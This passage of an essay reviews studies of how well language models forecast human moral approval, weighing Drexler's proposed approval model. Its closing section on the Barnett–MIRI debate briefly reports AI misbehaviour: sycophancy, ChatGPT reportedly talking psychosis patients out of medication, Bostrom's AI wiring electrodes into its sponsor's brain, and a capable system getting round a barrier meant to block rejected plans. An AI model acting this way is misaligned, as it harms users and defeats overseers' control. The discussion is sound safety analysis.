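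The table shows the total variation distance between each model's distribution of ratings and people's. This is the share of answers that would have to move to a different rating for the two distributions to match. With only two possible answers, it equals Russo and colleagues' measure.

| Model | One rating, asked 500 times | Share choosing each rating | Mean and standard deviation |
|---|---|---|---|
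| GPT-3.5 | 0.65 | 0.47 | 0.32 |
| GPT-4o-mini | 0.61 | 0.38 | 0.34 |
| GPT-5 | 0.54 | 0.27 | 0.30 |
| Qwen-3-32B | 0.63 | 0.55 | 0.37 |

Asking for the shares halved GPT-5's distance. Weaker models did better when estimating only two numbers, and Qwen gave usable shares for just 81 of the 144 scenarios. The best question therefore depends on the model, but repeated ratings gave the worst result on this measure for all four.

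The comparison changes two things at once. The repeated question asked the model for its own rating of the scenario, while the other questions asked it to predict the ratings of a sample of human participants. Some of the improvement may come from asking for a prediction at all, regardless of its form. A second experiment by Dillion and colleagues largely avoids this problem. It used 36 questions about family values from the International Social Survey Programme, which surveys representative samples in many countries. The repeated question told the model to answer as one randomly selected participant, so both kinds of question asked about people.

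Asking for the shares still helped a great deal. For the pooled answers from 32 countries, it reduced GPT-4.1's distance from 0.52 to 0.13 and Llama 3.3 70B's from 0.55 to 0.24. The survey data came out after both models' training had ended, so the models could not have memorised it. But their training data may have included earlier rounds of the same survey, which could have helped because attitudes to working mothers or marriage don't change completely in a decade.

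*When Synthetic Users Fail* (2026) reports the same contrast for the General Social Survey, a long-running survey of Americans. It uses Jensen-Shannon divergence, another measure of the difference between two distributions, which is 0 when they are identical. The divergence was 0.011 to 0.023 when the researchers asked models for a distribution and 0.056 to 0.090 when they asked for single answers.

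### Missing knowledge or the wrong question

These results suggest that at least half of the gap in GPT-5's repeated ratings, and three-quarters of the gap in GPT-4.1's survey answers, came from the way the researchers asked. The models could provide the information when asked a different question. This favours Drexler's claim, because a system that needs to know how divided people are can ask a model for the percentages.

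The rest of the gap is harder to explain. Some of it is sampling error among the participants, but some is probably knowledge the model lacks. GPT-5 was much better at predicting people's average rating of an act than at predicting how much they would disagree about it. Its estimates of the average ratings had a correlation of 0.97 with the actual averages. Its estimates of the standard deviations had a correlation of 0.53 with the actual ones, so they explained about 28% of the variation in how much people disagreed.

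Further training may also have made the spread of opinion harder to recover. *SimBench* (2025) found that models trained to follow instructions were generally more accurate on questions where people agreed, while base models were more accurate on questions that divided people. The training may encourage a model to settle on one answer. However, a base model that spread its probabilities widely over the options, whatever the question, would produce the same pattern. To show that base models contain more information about disagreement, researchers would have to test whether the models can distinguish divisive questions from uncontroversial ones.

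The same proportions may not apply to Russo and colleagues' dilemmas, which are longer and messier than a one-line scenario. We could test this by giving a model each dilemma and asking how many of the commenters would accept the behaviour. If the distance fell to about 8 points, the models would not have needed the value profiles, but if it stayed near 22, the profiles must have supplied something the models lacked.

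### Knowing when people disagree and knowing when the forecast is wrong

Drexler's rule for when to ask a human depends on the system recognising uncertain cases. A case can be uncertain because people disagree about it or because the model's forecast may be wrong, and Dillion and colleagues tested both. Models were fairly good at identifying disagreement. GPT-5 estimated the standard deviation of people's ratings reasonably well, and it was less confident about scenarios where those ratings varied more (a correlation of −0.44).

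A model's confidence was a poor guide to its own errors. For GPT-5, the correlation between confidence and the size of the error in the average rating was −0.02, or no relation. For GPT-4o-mini it was 0.20, so that model was slightly more confident when it was further off. One reason may be that a model's training text contains almost nothing about that model's own mistakes, although people write a great deal about what divides them.

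The test was somewhat unfair because it asked the models how confident they were in their own moral ratings, not in their predictions of people's ratings. For the family survey, the researchers did ask about confidence in a forecast of the average answer. Across countries and questions, Llama's errors were somewhat smaller when it was more confident (r = −0.22), but GPT-4.1's confidence was unrelated to its errors (r = −0.04).

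A system could therefore use a model to flag acts that would divide a town evenly. It would need another way to catch acts that everyone would object to but that the model confidently predicts nobody will.

### Political leanings

Even when a model predicts an average judgment well, the question remains which people that average represents. In *Differences in the Moral Foundations of Large Language Models*, Kirgis (2025) gave 21 models 116 short descriptions of somebody doing something wrong, such as a student copying a classmate's answers in an exam or a girl taking the car against her father's orders. Each description mainly concerns one moral foundation. The models rated how wrong the behaviour was from 0 to 4, and Kirgis compared their ratings with those of a nationally representative sample of Americans from 2015.

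The models ranked the moral foundations in roughly the same order as people did, but they judged breaches of care, fairness and liberty more severely and breaches of loyalty, authority and sanctity less severely. In surveys of Americans, liberals give more weight to care and fairness than to the other foundations, while conservatives weigh them more equally. Kirgis therefore describes the models as overvaluing liberal foundations. The gap between models and people was largest for loyalty, particularly in OpenAI's models.

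Kirgis reduced each model's ratings to a position on a two-dimensional chart and found that larger and more capable models were generally further from the human sample. The most capable models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google were far from the human average, while smaller and older models, and those from Meta, DeepSeek and xAI, were closer. If this trend is real, developers can't expect the political lean to disappear as models improve, though they might expect factual mistakes to become less common.

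Kirgis asked the models for their own verdicts rather than for predictions of Americans' judgments, so the study doesn't show that the models would mispredict those judgments. The trend with capability may also apply only to verdicts, if developers train their most capable models more in what to say when asked for an opinion.

Kirgis calls the results preliminary and notes that they rest on few questions and a single human sample. That sample is also a decade older than the models, and Americans' views of some of these acts may have changed since. The study can't identify the cause of the lean either. Kirgis suggests that loyalty often conflicts with honesty, and developers train models to be honest. If so, a model that refuses to cover for a friend would look liberal on this measure even if it hadn't learned liberal political views.

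*AI Psychometrics* had earlier given older models a standard questionnaire on moral foundations and found the opposite lean. The models put more weight on authority, loyalty and purity than politically moderate Americans did. The two studies used different models and different kinds of question, since the questionnaire asks about general principles and Kirgis used particular acts. Kirgis cites Nunes and colleagues (2024), who found that models' answers to the two kinds of question are inconsistent with each other. A developer who tried to correct a model's politics by shifting all its forecasts in one direction might therefore make some of them worse.

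A system that affects the public needs separate forecasts of approval for liberals and conservatives, because even an accurate national average may describe neither group. Researchers have to check each forecast against the group it describes.

### Stereotypes of other cultures

Aliah Zewail, Alexandra Figueroa, Jesse Graham and Mohammad Atari, a psychologist at the University of Massachusetts Amherst, asked language models to predict the moral views of people in different countries. Their paper, *Moral Stereotyping in Large Language Models*, appeared in the *Proceedings of the National Academy of Sciences* in 2026, and Dolan (2026) describes the method in *Scientists tested AI's moral compass*. People in 48 countries, 90,802 in all, had rated statements about care, equality, proportionality (rewarding people according to merit), loyalty, authority and purity from 1 to 5. The researchers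 asked versions of GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and GPT-4o how the average person in each country would answer, and repeated every question ten times.

The models overestimated the overall moral concern of some Western countries, including the United States, Canada and Australia, and underestimated that of non-Western countries such as Nigeria, Morocco and Indonesia. Across countries, they tended to overestimate care and underestimate purity. A country's total error, calculated as the square root of the sum of its squared errors on the six values, was largest in the Middle East and sub-Saharan Africa.

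Several checks make it less likely that the result depends on one feature of the study's design. In nine countries where English is not the main language, the researchers surveyed another 4,666 people in the local languages and questioned the models in the same languages. The models still underestimated the moral values of non-Western populations. They also did so when the researchers used a different theory of morality and data from 63 countries. Vicario, Bilancini and Boncinelli (2026) also found that changing the language doesn't solve the problem. Their model's moral evaluations varied with the language of the question, but not in a way that reproduced the differences between countries, and they fitted Western, rich and democratic countries best.

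Atari and his colleagues interpret the errors as stereotyping, like the misjudgments people make about groups they know little about. Another explanation is that models give answers close to a worldwide average when they have little information about a country. If people in Nigeria and Morocco express more moral concern than people in Canada, such a model would underestimate moral concern in Nigeria and Morocco and overestimate it in Canada, even if it had learned no stereotypes about them. This would fit Eriksson and colleagues' finding that models understate how much everyday norms differ between societies. The remedy depends on which explanation is right, because more information about Morocco would help a model that lacks it, but a model that has learned foreigners' opinions of Moroccans needs better sources.

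The survey may explain some of the gap. Its participants answered online, so they may be more educated and more connected to the rest of the world than others in their countries, although the researchers adjusted for age and sex. People in some countries are also more likely to agree with survey statements regardless of content, which would raise those countries' scores on all six values. A model that didn't reflect this tendency would seem to underestimate those countries' morality. The models are also old, so the results may not hold for current systems.

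In Dillion and colleagues' family survey, which used representative samples from 32 countries, GPT-4.1 and Llama 3.3 were not simply accurate in the West and inaccurate elsewhere. GPT-4.1's forecasts of average answers were closest for the United States, but they were worst for Japan, Greece, France, Taiwan and Denmark, and India and South Africa fell in the better half. Llama 3.3 did best on India and South Africa. A small error doesn't prove that a model captures a country's views well, because averages near the middle of the scale are easy to forecast.

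Sparse records are still a plausible cause of many of the errors. *Simulating human well-being with large language models* compared models' predictions of life satisfaction with the answers of 64,000 people in 64 countries, and found larger errors in countries with lower incomes and less internet access. Life satisfaction isn't approval, but the result is consistent with models learning less about people who write less online. Atari told Dolan that forecasts may be more accurate for countries with greater press freedom. So Drexler's first premise, that the records contain enough evidence, probably holds better for some populations than for others, and better use of the existing text can't fully correct for judgments that nobody wrote down.

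### Forecasts for one person

An assistant often has to predict what a particular client will accept, and knowing the client's country helps only a little. Dillion and colleagues gave Llama 3.3 profiles of 16,000 participants in the family survey, listing each person's sex, age, country, education, employment, religion and whether they lived in a city or the countryside. The model then predicted each person's answers to the 36 questions.

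Across about 547,000 answers, the predictions had a correlation of 0.28 with the actual answers, so they accounted for about 8% of the variance. The mean squared error was 1.84, which corresponds to a typical error of about 1.4 points on scales that often ran from 1 to 5. Some of this limited success must come from knowing which questions attract higher answers, which doesn't require a profile.

Guessing 2.86, the overall average, for everyone's answer to every question would have produced a smaller error than the model did. The published correlation, regression slope and average error together imply that the variance of people's answers was at most about 1.6, so the mean squared error of this method would also have been at most about 1.6, compared with the model's 1.84. The model did worse because it treated weak clues as strong ones. If being religious makes someone slightly more likely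 to oppose divorce, the safest forecast moves slightly in that direction, but a model playing a religious participant may simply oppose it. Rescaling the model's answers could correct the exaggeration, but with a correlation of 0.28 it would still leave about 92% of the variance unexplained.

*When Synthetic Users Fail* similarly reports that language models predicted individual answers less accurately than methods that used no language model, even when the scoring gave credit for near misses. The same models came close to the distribution of answers for whole groups. A company could therefore use them to estimate how many customers would object to a new policy, but not to identify which ones.

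A person's past behaviour should be more informative than their age or religion, but that depends on what the model receives. Russo and colleagues inferred Reddit commenters' age, gender and political leaning from the other forums they had posted in, which reduced each posting history to three numbers and lost nearly all of its useful information. They then had a model answer as each of these people. The resulting distributions were 27 points from the real ones, slightly worse than the 25 points GPT-4o-mini achieved without profiles.

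Past answers avoid that loss but have limits. Suppose people differ in their general strictness with a standard deviation of 1 point, and each person's verdict on a particular act departs from that general tendency with a standard deviation of 2 points. Someone who forecasts only the average verdict will make errors with a standard deviation of about 2.24 points. Knowing eight of the person's past verdicts on unrelated acts reduces this to about 2.08, but even a thousand can't reduce it below 2, because they show only how strict the person is in general.

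A person's past verdicts on similar acts can predict their approval much better than a demographic profile can. If a client has rejected three flights that leave before seven in the morning, a travel assistant can predict the reaction to a fourth without knowing the client's religion. The written criteria in Personalized RewardBench may have worked well partly for the same reason, since they described the preference directly, while a demographic profile gives only indirect evidence of it.

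Until an assistant has such evidence, it has to decide when to ask its client. In the family survey, Llama's confidence in its predictions for individuals correlated only weakly (−0.14) with the size of its errors. An assistant that asked only when its confidence was low would therefore miss many of its errors.

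## Unfamiliar cases and the reasons behind verdicts

A model's forecasts are hardest to trust in cases unlike anything in its training data, and few tests so far include such cases. The scenarios behind the correlation of 0.95 came from five published papers. GPT-3.5 may have been trained on those papers, including their ratings, or on thousands of similar sentences about people who whip animals or cheat in exams, so the close match could come from familiarity. *Beyond Verdicts*, by Snoswell, Kilov and Lazar, surveyed 69 papers that evaluate the moral competence of language models and found that 66 used fixed sets of cases, which newer models may have seen in training.

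### Changing a few words and the whole meaning

Schröder, Morgenroth and colleagues (2025), in *Large Language Models Do Not Simulate Human Psychology*, changed a few words in each of 30 of the scenarios to alter its meaning. They randomly assigned 374 people in the United States to rate either the original or the reworded acts, from −4 (extremely unethical) to +4 (extremely ethical). GPT-3.5, GPT-4o-mini, Llama 3.1 70B and Centaur rated both versions. Centaur is that Llama model, further trained on about ten million human responses from 160 psychology experiments. Its developers claim that it can simulate behaviour in any experiment that can be described in words.

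In one original scenario, somebody cuts off a local elder's beard "to shame him". Changing one letter turns this into "to shave him", which a barber or nurse might do. People's average rating rose from −2.94 to 0.48. GPT-4o-mini's rose from −3.90 to −3.82, so its error grew from about one point to more than four. The table shows this case and five others.

| Original act | Reworded act | People | GPT-4o-mini |
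|---|---|---|---|
| Cutting an elder's beard to shame him | To shave him | −2.94 → 0.48 | −3.90 → −3.82 |
| Closing a lift door on an elderly neighbour | On an elderly mosquito | −2.36 → 1.22 | −3.47 → −3.28 |
| Campaigning to free wrongfully convicted prisoners | Rightfully convicted prisoners | 2.60 → −1.35 | 3.86 → 3.81 |
| Setting traps to kill stray cats | To kill rats | −2.78 → 1.24 | −3.96 → −1.59 |
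| Helping a man in a wheelchair across a busy intersection | Into a busy intersection | 3.32 → 1.76 | 3.76 → 3.60 |
| Driving an hour out of one's way for a friend | A second out of one's way | 3.14 → 3.01 | 3.78 → 3.76 |

Some participants probably skimmed too, since people on average approved of helping a man in a wheelchair into traffic. But participants noticed most of the changes. Across all 30 acts, GPT-4o-mini's mean absolute error, calculated from the published ratings, rose from 0.89 points with the original wording to 2.78 with the new wording. Answering 0 every time would have given an error of only 1.1 on the reworded acts. A system that acted without asking whenever GPT-4o-mini's forecast was above 3 would have carried out three reworded acts that people on average disapproved of, including the campaign for the rightfully convicted.

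The other models also did much worse on the reworded acts:

| Model | r with people, original acts | r with people, reworded acts | Average change in rating |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 0.97 | 0.46 | 0.75 |
| GPT-4o-mini | 0.99 | 0.53 | 0.42 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 0.99 | 0.64 | 1.18 |
| Centaur | 0.99 | 0.61 | 1.25 |

People changed their ratings by 2.20 points on average. Their ratings of the original acts correlated at 0.54 with their ratings of the reworded ones. A program that repeated people's old ratings would therefore have beaten GPT-3.5 and matched GPT-4o-mini. Llama and Centaur did only slightly better.

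The original acts also test little more than whether a model can tell good from bad. People rated all 30 either below −1.9 or above 2.3, so a program that gave every good act one score and every bad act another would also have reached a correlation of 0.99. The reworded acts are harder partly because their average ratings are closer together, but this explains little of the fall in correlation. If GPT-4o-mini's errors after a straight-line correction had stayed the same size, the narrower range would have lowered its correlation only to about 0.95, but it fell to 0.53.

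### Weak models or a deeper fault

One could reply that these models were small or old. Stronger ones existed when the preprint appeared in August 2025, and the models available in late 2026 are much better still at tasks that require careful reading.

The results give this reply some support. Llama changed its ratings almost three times as much as GPT-4o-mini did, so the insensitivity varies between models. Even in 2021, Delphi distinguished killing a bear from killing one to save a child. But Centaur, which was trained on millions of human responses, did no better than the Llama model it was built from, which suggests that more data from ordinary experiments wouldn't fix the problem.

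Schröder and colleagues see a more basic fault. They argue that because language models learn from sequences of text, we should expect them to generalise to similar text and not to similar meanings. GPT-4o-mini's ratings fit this only roughly, since its rating rose by 2.4 points when "stray cats" became "rats" and nearly all the other words stayed the same. Schröder and colleagues also cite a proof by van Rooij and colleagues (2024) that no feasible method can learn from observations alone to respond as people do to every possible input. If the proof is right, any approval model will fail somewhere. But Drexler asked for a limited model, and the proof doesn't show how common the failures are or whether they include the cases that matter.

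Repeating the experiment on the strongest current models would be a better way to settle the question. It would need rewordings that the models can't have read, and it should ask them to predict people's ratings. Schröder and colleagues gave the models example ratings but asked them how ethical each act was, not how people would rate it. The models also received the same warning as the participants that strange words were not mistakes, so silent correction of apparent typos is a poor explanation for their answers.

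### Changing the wording and keeping the meaning

An approval model should also give the same answer when only the wording changes. Oh and Demberg presented the Moral Machine's dilemmas to four open models in 16 forms, varying details such as the order of the two options, their labels and the punctuation between parts of the prompt. Llama 3.1 70B gave the same answer to all 16 forms in 12.6% of dilemmas, Llama 3 8B did so in 1.3%, and two older models almost never did.

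The 12.6% figure sounds worse than it is, because small rates of change add up over 16 forms. Compared with the original prompt, Llama 3.1 70B changed 16% of its answers on average when the options were still labelled "Case 1" and "Case 2", and 25% when they were labelled "(A)" and "(B)". If those changes had been spread randomly across dilemmas, the model would have given 16 identical answers in only about 3% of dilemmas. The changes must therefore have clustered in certain dilemmas, presumably ones where the model had no strong leaning. The models were also much more reliable when the car could avoid killing anyone.

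Oh and Demberg also found that in Takemoto's original set of dilemmas, the option that spared the passengers always had the same label, so a model that always picked that label would seem to have the strongest possible preference for passengers. If the later studies generated their dilemmas in the same way, Gemini 1.5 Flash's swing from sparing passengers to sparing pedestrians may only reflect a new version's preference for a different label. In dilemmas between humans and pets, the labels were less imbalanced, at about 75 to 25. Always picking one label could then produce an apparent preference of about 0.5 for humans, but not one as strong as GPT-4's.

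These models date from 2023 and 2024, and the largest was the steadiest. A system can also detect this kind of instability fairly easily by asking a model the same question in several forms and consulting a human if the answers conflict. That check wouldn't have caught GPT-4o-mini's mistake about the beard, because the model gave nearly the same wrong rating all ten times, with a standard deviation of 0.17.

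### Scenarios that nobody had published

A reworded scenario is still mostly familiar. *Discerning What Matters* (Kilov, Hendy and colleagues, 2026) compared models with people on 12 published scenarios and then on 12 that had never been public. Six models, including GPT-4o, o1 and Claude 3.7 Sonnet, and a group of laypeople completed five tasks for each scenario: listing its morally relevant features, weighting them, explaining why they mattered, reaching a conclusion and identifying what other information would help. Nearly 600 other people in each experiment then compared pairs of answers on each task.

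The new scenarios came from an unpublished collection of stories. The researchers had GPT-4o remove morally loaded words, and the scenarios mixed relevant details with irrelevant ones. Published scenarios usually contain little besides the relevant facts, so a model has less to sort through.

On the published scenarios, no model did significantly worse than the laypeople on any task, and several did better. On the new ones, three of the six models were worse than the laypeople at identifying the relevant features. Claude 3.7 Sonnet changed the most. The researchers' estimates imply that a judge would prefer its list of features to the layperson's 53% of the time on published scenarios and 41% on new ones. (The formula is the same one that turns reward models' scores into probabilities.) No model differed significantly from the laypeople in giving reasons or reaching a clear conclusion. The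 second experiment also included professional moral philosophers, whose answers were no better than the laypeople's on any task.

The fall from 53% to 41% is moderate, though Kilov and colleagues call this a striking reversal, and the other three models stayed level with the laypeople. The researchers had also picked the best of several human answers for each scenario, so the models were compared with good lay answers rather than typical ones. The experiments don't isolate the effect of unfamiliarity, because the new scenarios were both unpublished and full of irrelevant detail. GPT-4o's editing may also have made the stories easier for GPT-4o itself.

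The study also measured the quality of the models' answers rather than their ability to forecast people's judgments of the stories. But forecasting still requires noticing the detail that people will object to, and real plans are more like the cluttered stories than like one-line scenarios. If a drainage plan mentions on page 40 that the route crosses a cemetery, a model that overlooks this will predict no objections. Snoswell and colleagues found only one paper among the 69 that made models extract the relevant facts from a raw stream of information.

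A cleaner experiment would have models forecast people's ratings of published and unpublished stories, each with and without the irrelevant detail. If forecasts were worse only for the unpublished stories, familiarity would explain the models' earlier success. If they were worse only for stories with the irrelevant detail, the models would need help finding the relevant facts, and another system could provide that help.

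### The same verdict for different reasons

A model that accurately predicts verdicts on familiar cases may be less accurate on new ones if it relies on different features of the case than people do. *Agreement Is Not Alignment* examines this with 500 items from ETHICS, 100 from each of its five parts. Three people from a pool of five gave a verdict on each item and, in three of the parts, chose their reasons from a list. Claude Sonnet 4.5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and ChatGPT 5.2 matched the majority verdict on 88% to 89% of items.

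The models' reasons matched people's less well. One item asks whether a driver should pay at a toll booth, and the driver answers, "No because I stole this car." Every person and every model rejected this excuse. Two of the three people chose "irrelevant" as the reason, since a driver owes the toll whether or not the car is stolen, while all the models chose "morally wrong". Across the items about excuses, people's most common reason was that an excuse was irrelevant (38%), while the three leading models chose "morally wrong" 57% of the time. People also cited broken promises far more often in these items than the models did.

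When annotators could choose several principles, the researchers measured overlap by dividing the number of principles that both chose by the number that either chose. For example, if a person chooses harm and promise-keeping and a model chooses harm and respect, the overlap is one third. When they could choose only one, the table shows how often the two choices matched.

| Reasons | Two people | A person and a model | Two leading models |
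|---|---|---|---|
| Principles, everyday acts | 0.42 | 0.35 | 0.69 |
| Principles, excuses | 0.27 | 0.24 | 0.48 |
| Status of an excuse | 0.63 | 0.54 | 0.77 |
| Justice | 0.73 | 0.65 | 0.76 |

The paper emphasises that models' reasons overlap more with one another's than with people's. The overlap between two people is a more informative comparison, and it makes the models look much less strange. On everyday acts, a person's reasons overlapped with a model's by 0.35 and with another person's by 0.42. The middle column also includes four smaller open models, so the three leading ones may have been closer to people than it suggests. With five annotators, all of broadly Central European background, the study can't show how widely people's reasons vary. The models lean systematically towards some reasons, but much of the mismatch also exists between people.

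### What motives people suspect

Asking about motives avoids one weakness of that study, because people and models can rate motives on the same numerical scale. Wu and Dreher (2026), in *Human-like moral judgments conceal divergent motive attributions in large language models*, used a scenario in which a hospital doctor learns that a colleague billed an insurer for treatments that never took place. The doctor either says nothing or reports it within the hospital, to a regulator or to a newspaper. Two groups, of 125 and 742 people, had already rated the doctor's character and possible motives from 1 to 6. Five models, including GPT-4o and Gemini 2.5 Pro, answered the same questions while playing members of the German public.

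Most of the models reproduced the broad pattern in people's ratings of character, placing whistleblowers above the doctor who stayed silent. They were much worse at reproducing ratings of motives. The table shows how the smaller group's ratings and the models' ratings changed when the doctor reported the fraud instead of staying silent.

| Rating | People | Range across the five models |
|---|---|---|
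| Good character | +1.23 | +0.62 to +2.61 |
| Sense of duty | +2.55 | +0.62 to +4.95 |
| Wish to help others | −0.01 | +0.65 to +3.52 |
| Hostility to the colleague | +0.66 | −0.38 to +0.49 |

People thought the whistleblower was more dutiful and somewhat more likely to be hostile, but no kinder. Every model predicted that they would rate the whistleblower as kinder. This is direct evidence that the models mispredict what people think of someone, whether or not the error would lead to wrong verdicts elsewhere. Subtracting a constant from every rating wouldn't help, because people's kindness ratings hardly changed. However, the evidence comes from a single scenario, and Wu and Dreher did not preregister their analysis.

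Among people, each extra point of suspected hostility went with an estimated fall of 0.13 to 0.15 points in the rating of character. In four of the five models the link was weaker, ranging from a fall of 0.07 points to a slight rise. These models might therefore rate the character of a whistleblower with an obvious grudge higher than people would.

### When different reasons lead to different verdicts

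Two reasons can support the same verdict as long as the features they depend on occur together. Suppose that people condemn broken promises, while a model condemns harm. Breaking a promise usually hurts someone. If 95 in 100 familiar cases involve both features or neither, the model will agree with people on those 95. But if a woman promises her dying brother that she will burn his diaries unread, then reads them after the funeral without hurting anyone, people will condemn her and the model won't. In a test where each feature appeared in half the cases, independently of the other, agreement would fall to 50%.

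An AI system looking for new ways to achieve a goal might produce many such cases, because an unusual plan can separate things that normally go together. Wu and Dreher cite some evidence that models are less reliable in these cases. Cui, Li and Zhou (2025) repeated 156 psychology and management experiments on language models. The models reproduced simple effects more reliably than interactions, in which the effect of one feature depends on another.

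The argument assumes that a model's stated reason produces its verdict, which may be false. *Agreement Is Not Alignment* does not claim that it does, and one of its examples suggests otherwise. Asked whether he should walk the dog soon, a man answers, "No because I walked him yesterday." Several models rejected this excuse, as people did, but called it morally wrong, although walking a dog is not wrong. If they rejected excuses only when they involved wrongdoing, they should have accepted this one. They may have recognised that the excuse was irrelevant and then picked the wrong label for it. If so, they would probably also reject "No because I bought this car yesterday" at the toll booth, and the wrong label would do no harm.

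Different reasons sometimes seem to lead to different verdicts. In one case, a salesman claimed that he deserved a customer's recommendation because he had sold him a nice truck. All the annotators found this reasonable, but the three leading models did not. The models may apply a stricter standard than people do for what someone deserves.

Researchers could test the argument with pairs of new cases that separate the suspected reasons, such as a broken promise that hurts nobody and a harm that breaks no promise. People would rate both cases, and models would forecast the ratings without having to give reasons. The difference in stated reasons would matter for prediction if the forecasts followed harm alone, but not if they followed people's ratings. The size of the error matters as well. On Wu and Dreher's estimates, raising a whistleblower's apparent hostility by three points would lower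 people's rating of his character by about 0.4 points. The four models with a weaker link would underestimate this drop by about 0.2 to 0.5 points on a six-point scale, which is too little to turn a very good rating into a very bad one.

### When an AI system is the one acting

The approval model Drexler had in mind would restrain AI systems. It can't avoid unfamiliar cases, because it has to predict how people will react to what AI systems do, and the records mostly show people reacting to what other people do. Drexler's list does include science fiction, which contains plenty of robots, but few of them divide money or answer complaints on somebody's behalf.

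People don't always judge an act the same way when a machine performs it. In *Do people expect different behavior from large language models acting on their behalf?*, Niszczota and Antoniou (2026) tested this with the dictator game, in which one player divides a sum of money and the other has to accept the result. A representative sample of 1,153 British adults rated all 11 ways of dividing £10 in whole pounds. About half were told that the first player made the decision, and the rest that the first player had delegated it to a language model. Participants could earn a bonus by choosing the most common answer in their group, so they were reporting what they thought others found appropriate.

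Both groups rated an equal split the most appropriate. But participants rated eight of the 11 splits, including the equal one, as less appropriate when the language model made them. There was no clear difference for the remaining three, in which the other player received £8 or more. The eight ratings were 0.10 to 0.21 lower on a scale from −1 to 1. Neighbouring answers on this scale are two thirds of a point apart, so a drop of 0.2 is equivalent to three in ten people moving down by one answer. The effect is small, but it would matter for an act that people already found barely acceptable.

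Part of the disapproval may have been for the person who left the decision to a machine. But a general dislike of delegation should have lowered the ratings of every split, and it did not lower those of the most generous ones. Nearly twice as many people gave their highest rating to handing over the whole £10 when the language model did it, so some of them may expect a machine to be more generous than its user.

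A fixed penalty for acts by AI wouldn't be an adequate correction, because the effect also depends on the machine's role. In a second experiment, 1,505 American adults judged decisions in the ultimatum game, in which one player offers the other a share of some money and the other can reject the offer, leaving both with nothing. They found it more acceptable for a person to reject a language model's offer than a human's, but the difference was clear only for offers of 60% or more of the money. When the language model received the offer, they judged its rejections about the same as a person's.

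Niszczota and Antoniou studied people's judgments, not models' forecasts of them, and most other research provides little evidence about those forecasts. All but eight of the 69 papers that Snoswell and colleagues surveyed tested models on problems that a human would face. A high score on such tests doesn't show whether a model can predict how people will react when an AI system does the same thing as a human.

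A more specific description may solve part of the problem. If a system asks whether people would approve of "splitting the money £6 to £4", a model will probably answer as if a person were splitting it, so the description should state that the system intends to do so. Researchers could easily test whether this is enough by asking models to forecast both groups' ratings of the 11 splits, then checking whether the forecasts fall for the eight splits where people's ratings fell and stay about the same for the three most generous ones.

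## Whether accurate prediction makes AI safer

Drexler's fifth premise is that forecasts of people's reactions can guide or restrain AI systems. Even perfect forecasts would not by themselves change what a system does. In his 2023 comment, he imagined a system that at least tries to serve people and consults an approval model to learn how. Many researchers who worry about advanced AI think the hard part is getting a system to try, so they took little comfort in the discovery that language models encode a lot of information about what people approve of.

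### Barnett's argument

In *Evaluating the historical value misspecification argument*, Matthew Barnett (2023) addressed Eliezer Yudkowsky, Nate Soares and Rob Bensinger of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which had warned for years that AI systems might pursue the wrong goals. He argued that they should have taken some comfort from language models' ability to predict human approval.

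Barnett understood MIRI to have expected that developers could give a powerful system a safe goal only if they had a function that assigns every outcome a value and agrees reasonably well with people's own judgments. MIRI's writers had called this difficult because people care about so many things. In one of Yudkowsky's essays, someone wishes for their mother to be further from the centre of a burning building, and a genie can grant the wish by throwing her out. Soares wrote in 2016 that safely extracting preferences from a model of a human "would be no easy task".

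Barnett then observed that GPT-4 gave reasonable answers to ethical questions, about as good as an ordinary person's, and that it gave them to anyone who asked. He stressed the second point because a system might understand human values but lie about them or keep quiet, and then nobody could use its understanding to specify a goal. With GPT-4, developers could describe an outcome, ask whether it was good and use the answer. Barnett concluded that specifying human values, which is one part of making AI safe, had turned out easier than MIRI's earlier writing implied.

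He didn't claim that the whole problem was solved or that GPT-4 cared about people. He also denied saying that MIRI had expected AI to be unable to understand human values, and later complained that all three men had answered him as if he had said it.

Barnett based his view of GPT-4 on general experience with it. Later measurements support his view fairly well on average opinions of familiar acts, less well on how opinion is divided, and poorly on cases where a small change of wording turns one act into another. Most of his critics, however, were willing to grant that GPT-4's predictions were accurate.

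### Knowing and caring

Soares had already given the main objection, in a remark that Barnett quotes in a footnote. As Soares remembered the earlier debates, people had expected an AI to work out human values by reading Wikipedia and watching humans, "but the hard bit is in making it care". In his reply to the essay, Yudkowsky also distinguished what a system can predict from what it prefers. The distinction matters because a con artist, for example, also needs to predict accurately what his victims will approve of, and better predictions help him take more of their money.

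*Wouldn't AI recognize our intrinsic moral worth?*, a page on the website for Soares and Yudkowsky's book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, gives the example of ChatGPT, which seems to understand that people with psychosis should sleep regularly and take their medication, yet has talked some of them out of taking it. ChatGPT may not have recognised the psychosis in those conversations, in which case it lacked the relevant knowledge. Still, the example fits the evidence on sycophancy, where models withheld criticisms of users that they readily made of strangers.

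Barnett answered that he was talking about behaviour. He wrote that language models usually carry out instructions as the user meant them, whereas the older thought experiments had imagined systems that followed instructions literally, with disastrous results. He thought this should count as evidence that alignment is easier, whatever "caring" amounts to in a machine.

One critic responded that pessimists had already predicted good behaviour from weak systems. In *Superintelligence*, the philosopher Nick Bostrom imagined an AI whose goal is to make its project's sponsor happy. While it is weak, it can only do this in ordinary ways. Once it is clever enough, it puts electrodes in the pleasure centres of the sponsor's brain. Its goal never changes, and its early good behaviour is sincere. Barnett granted that safety might break down in more intelligent systems, but pointed out that the models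 of the time showed no sign of pursuing any long-term plan.

Evidence from chatbots can't settle this, because both sides expected chatbots to behave well. Better evidence would come from systems that can make long plans and would gain something by ignoring people's wishes.

The objection applies less to Drexler's proposal than to Barnett's essay, because the predictor and the system that acts can be separate. The predictor only has to answer a question accurately. The system that acts doesn't need a motive to follow the answer if something else can stop it from carrying out a rejected plan. Building that barrier is a hard engineering problem, and a capable system might find a way round it, but the difficulty doesn't come from the predictor's lack of good motives.

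Another critic doubted that the predictor adds much, because developers could always have phoned a random person and asked what was good, and nobody thought that this would solve the alignment problem. The comparison is fair as far as accuracy goes, but a system that takes thousands of small actions a day can't phone someone before each one. It can query a model instead, and phone someone only when the model's prediction is uncertain.

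### Whether anyone should have been surprised

Yudkowsky also replied that at no point since 1996 had he thought it would be hard for a superintelligence to predict what a human would give a thumbs up. Another participant recalled predicting, in late 2021 or early 2022, that ethical questions would be no harder for language models than other questions. If MIRI's view already implied that machines could predict human approval, language models' success at doing so is hardly evidence against that view.

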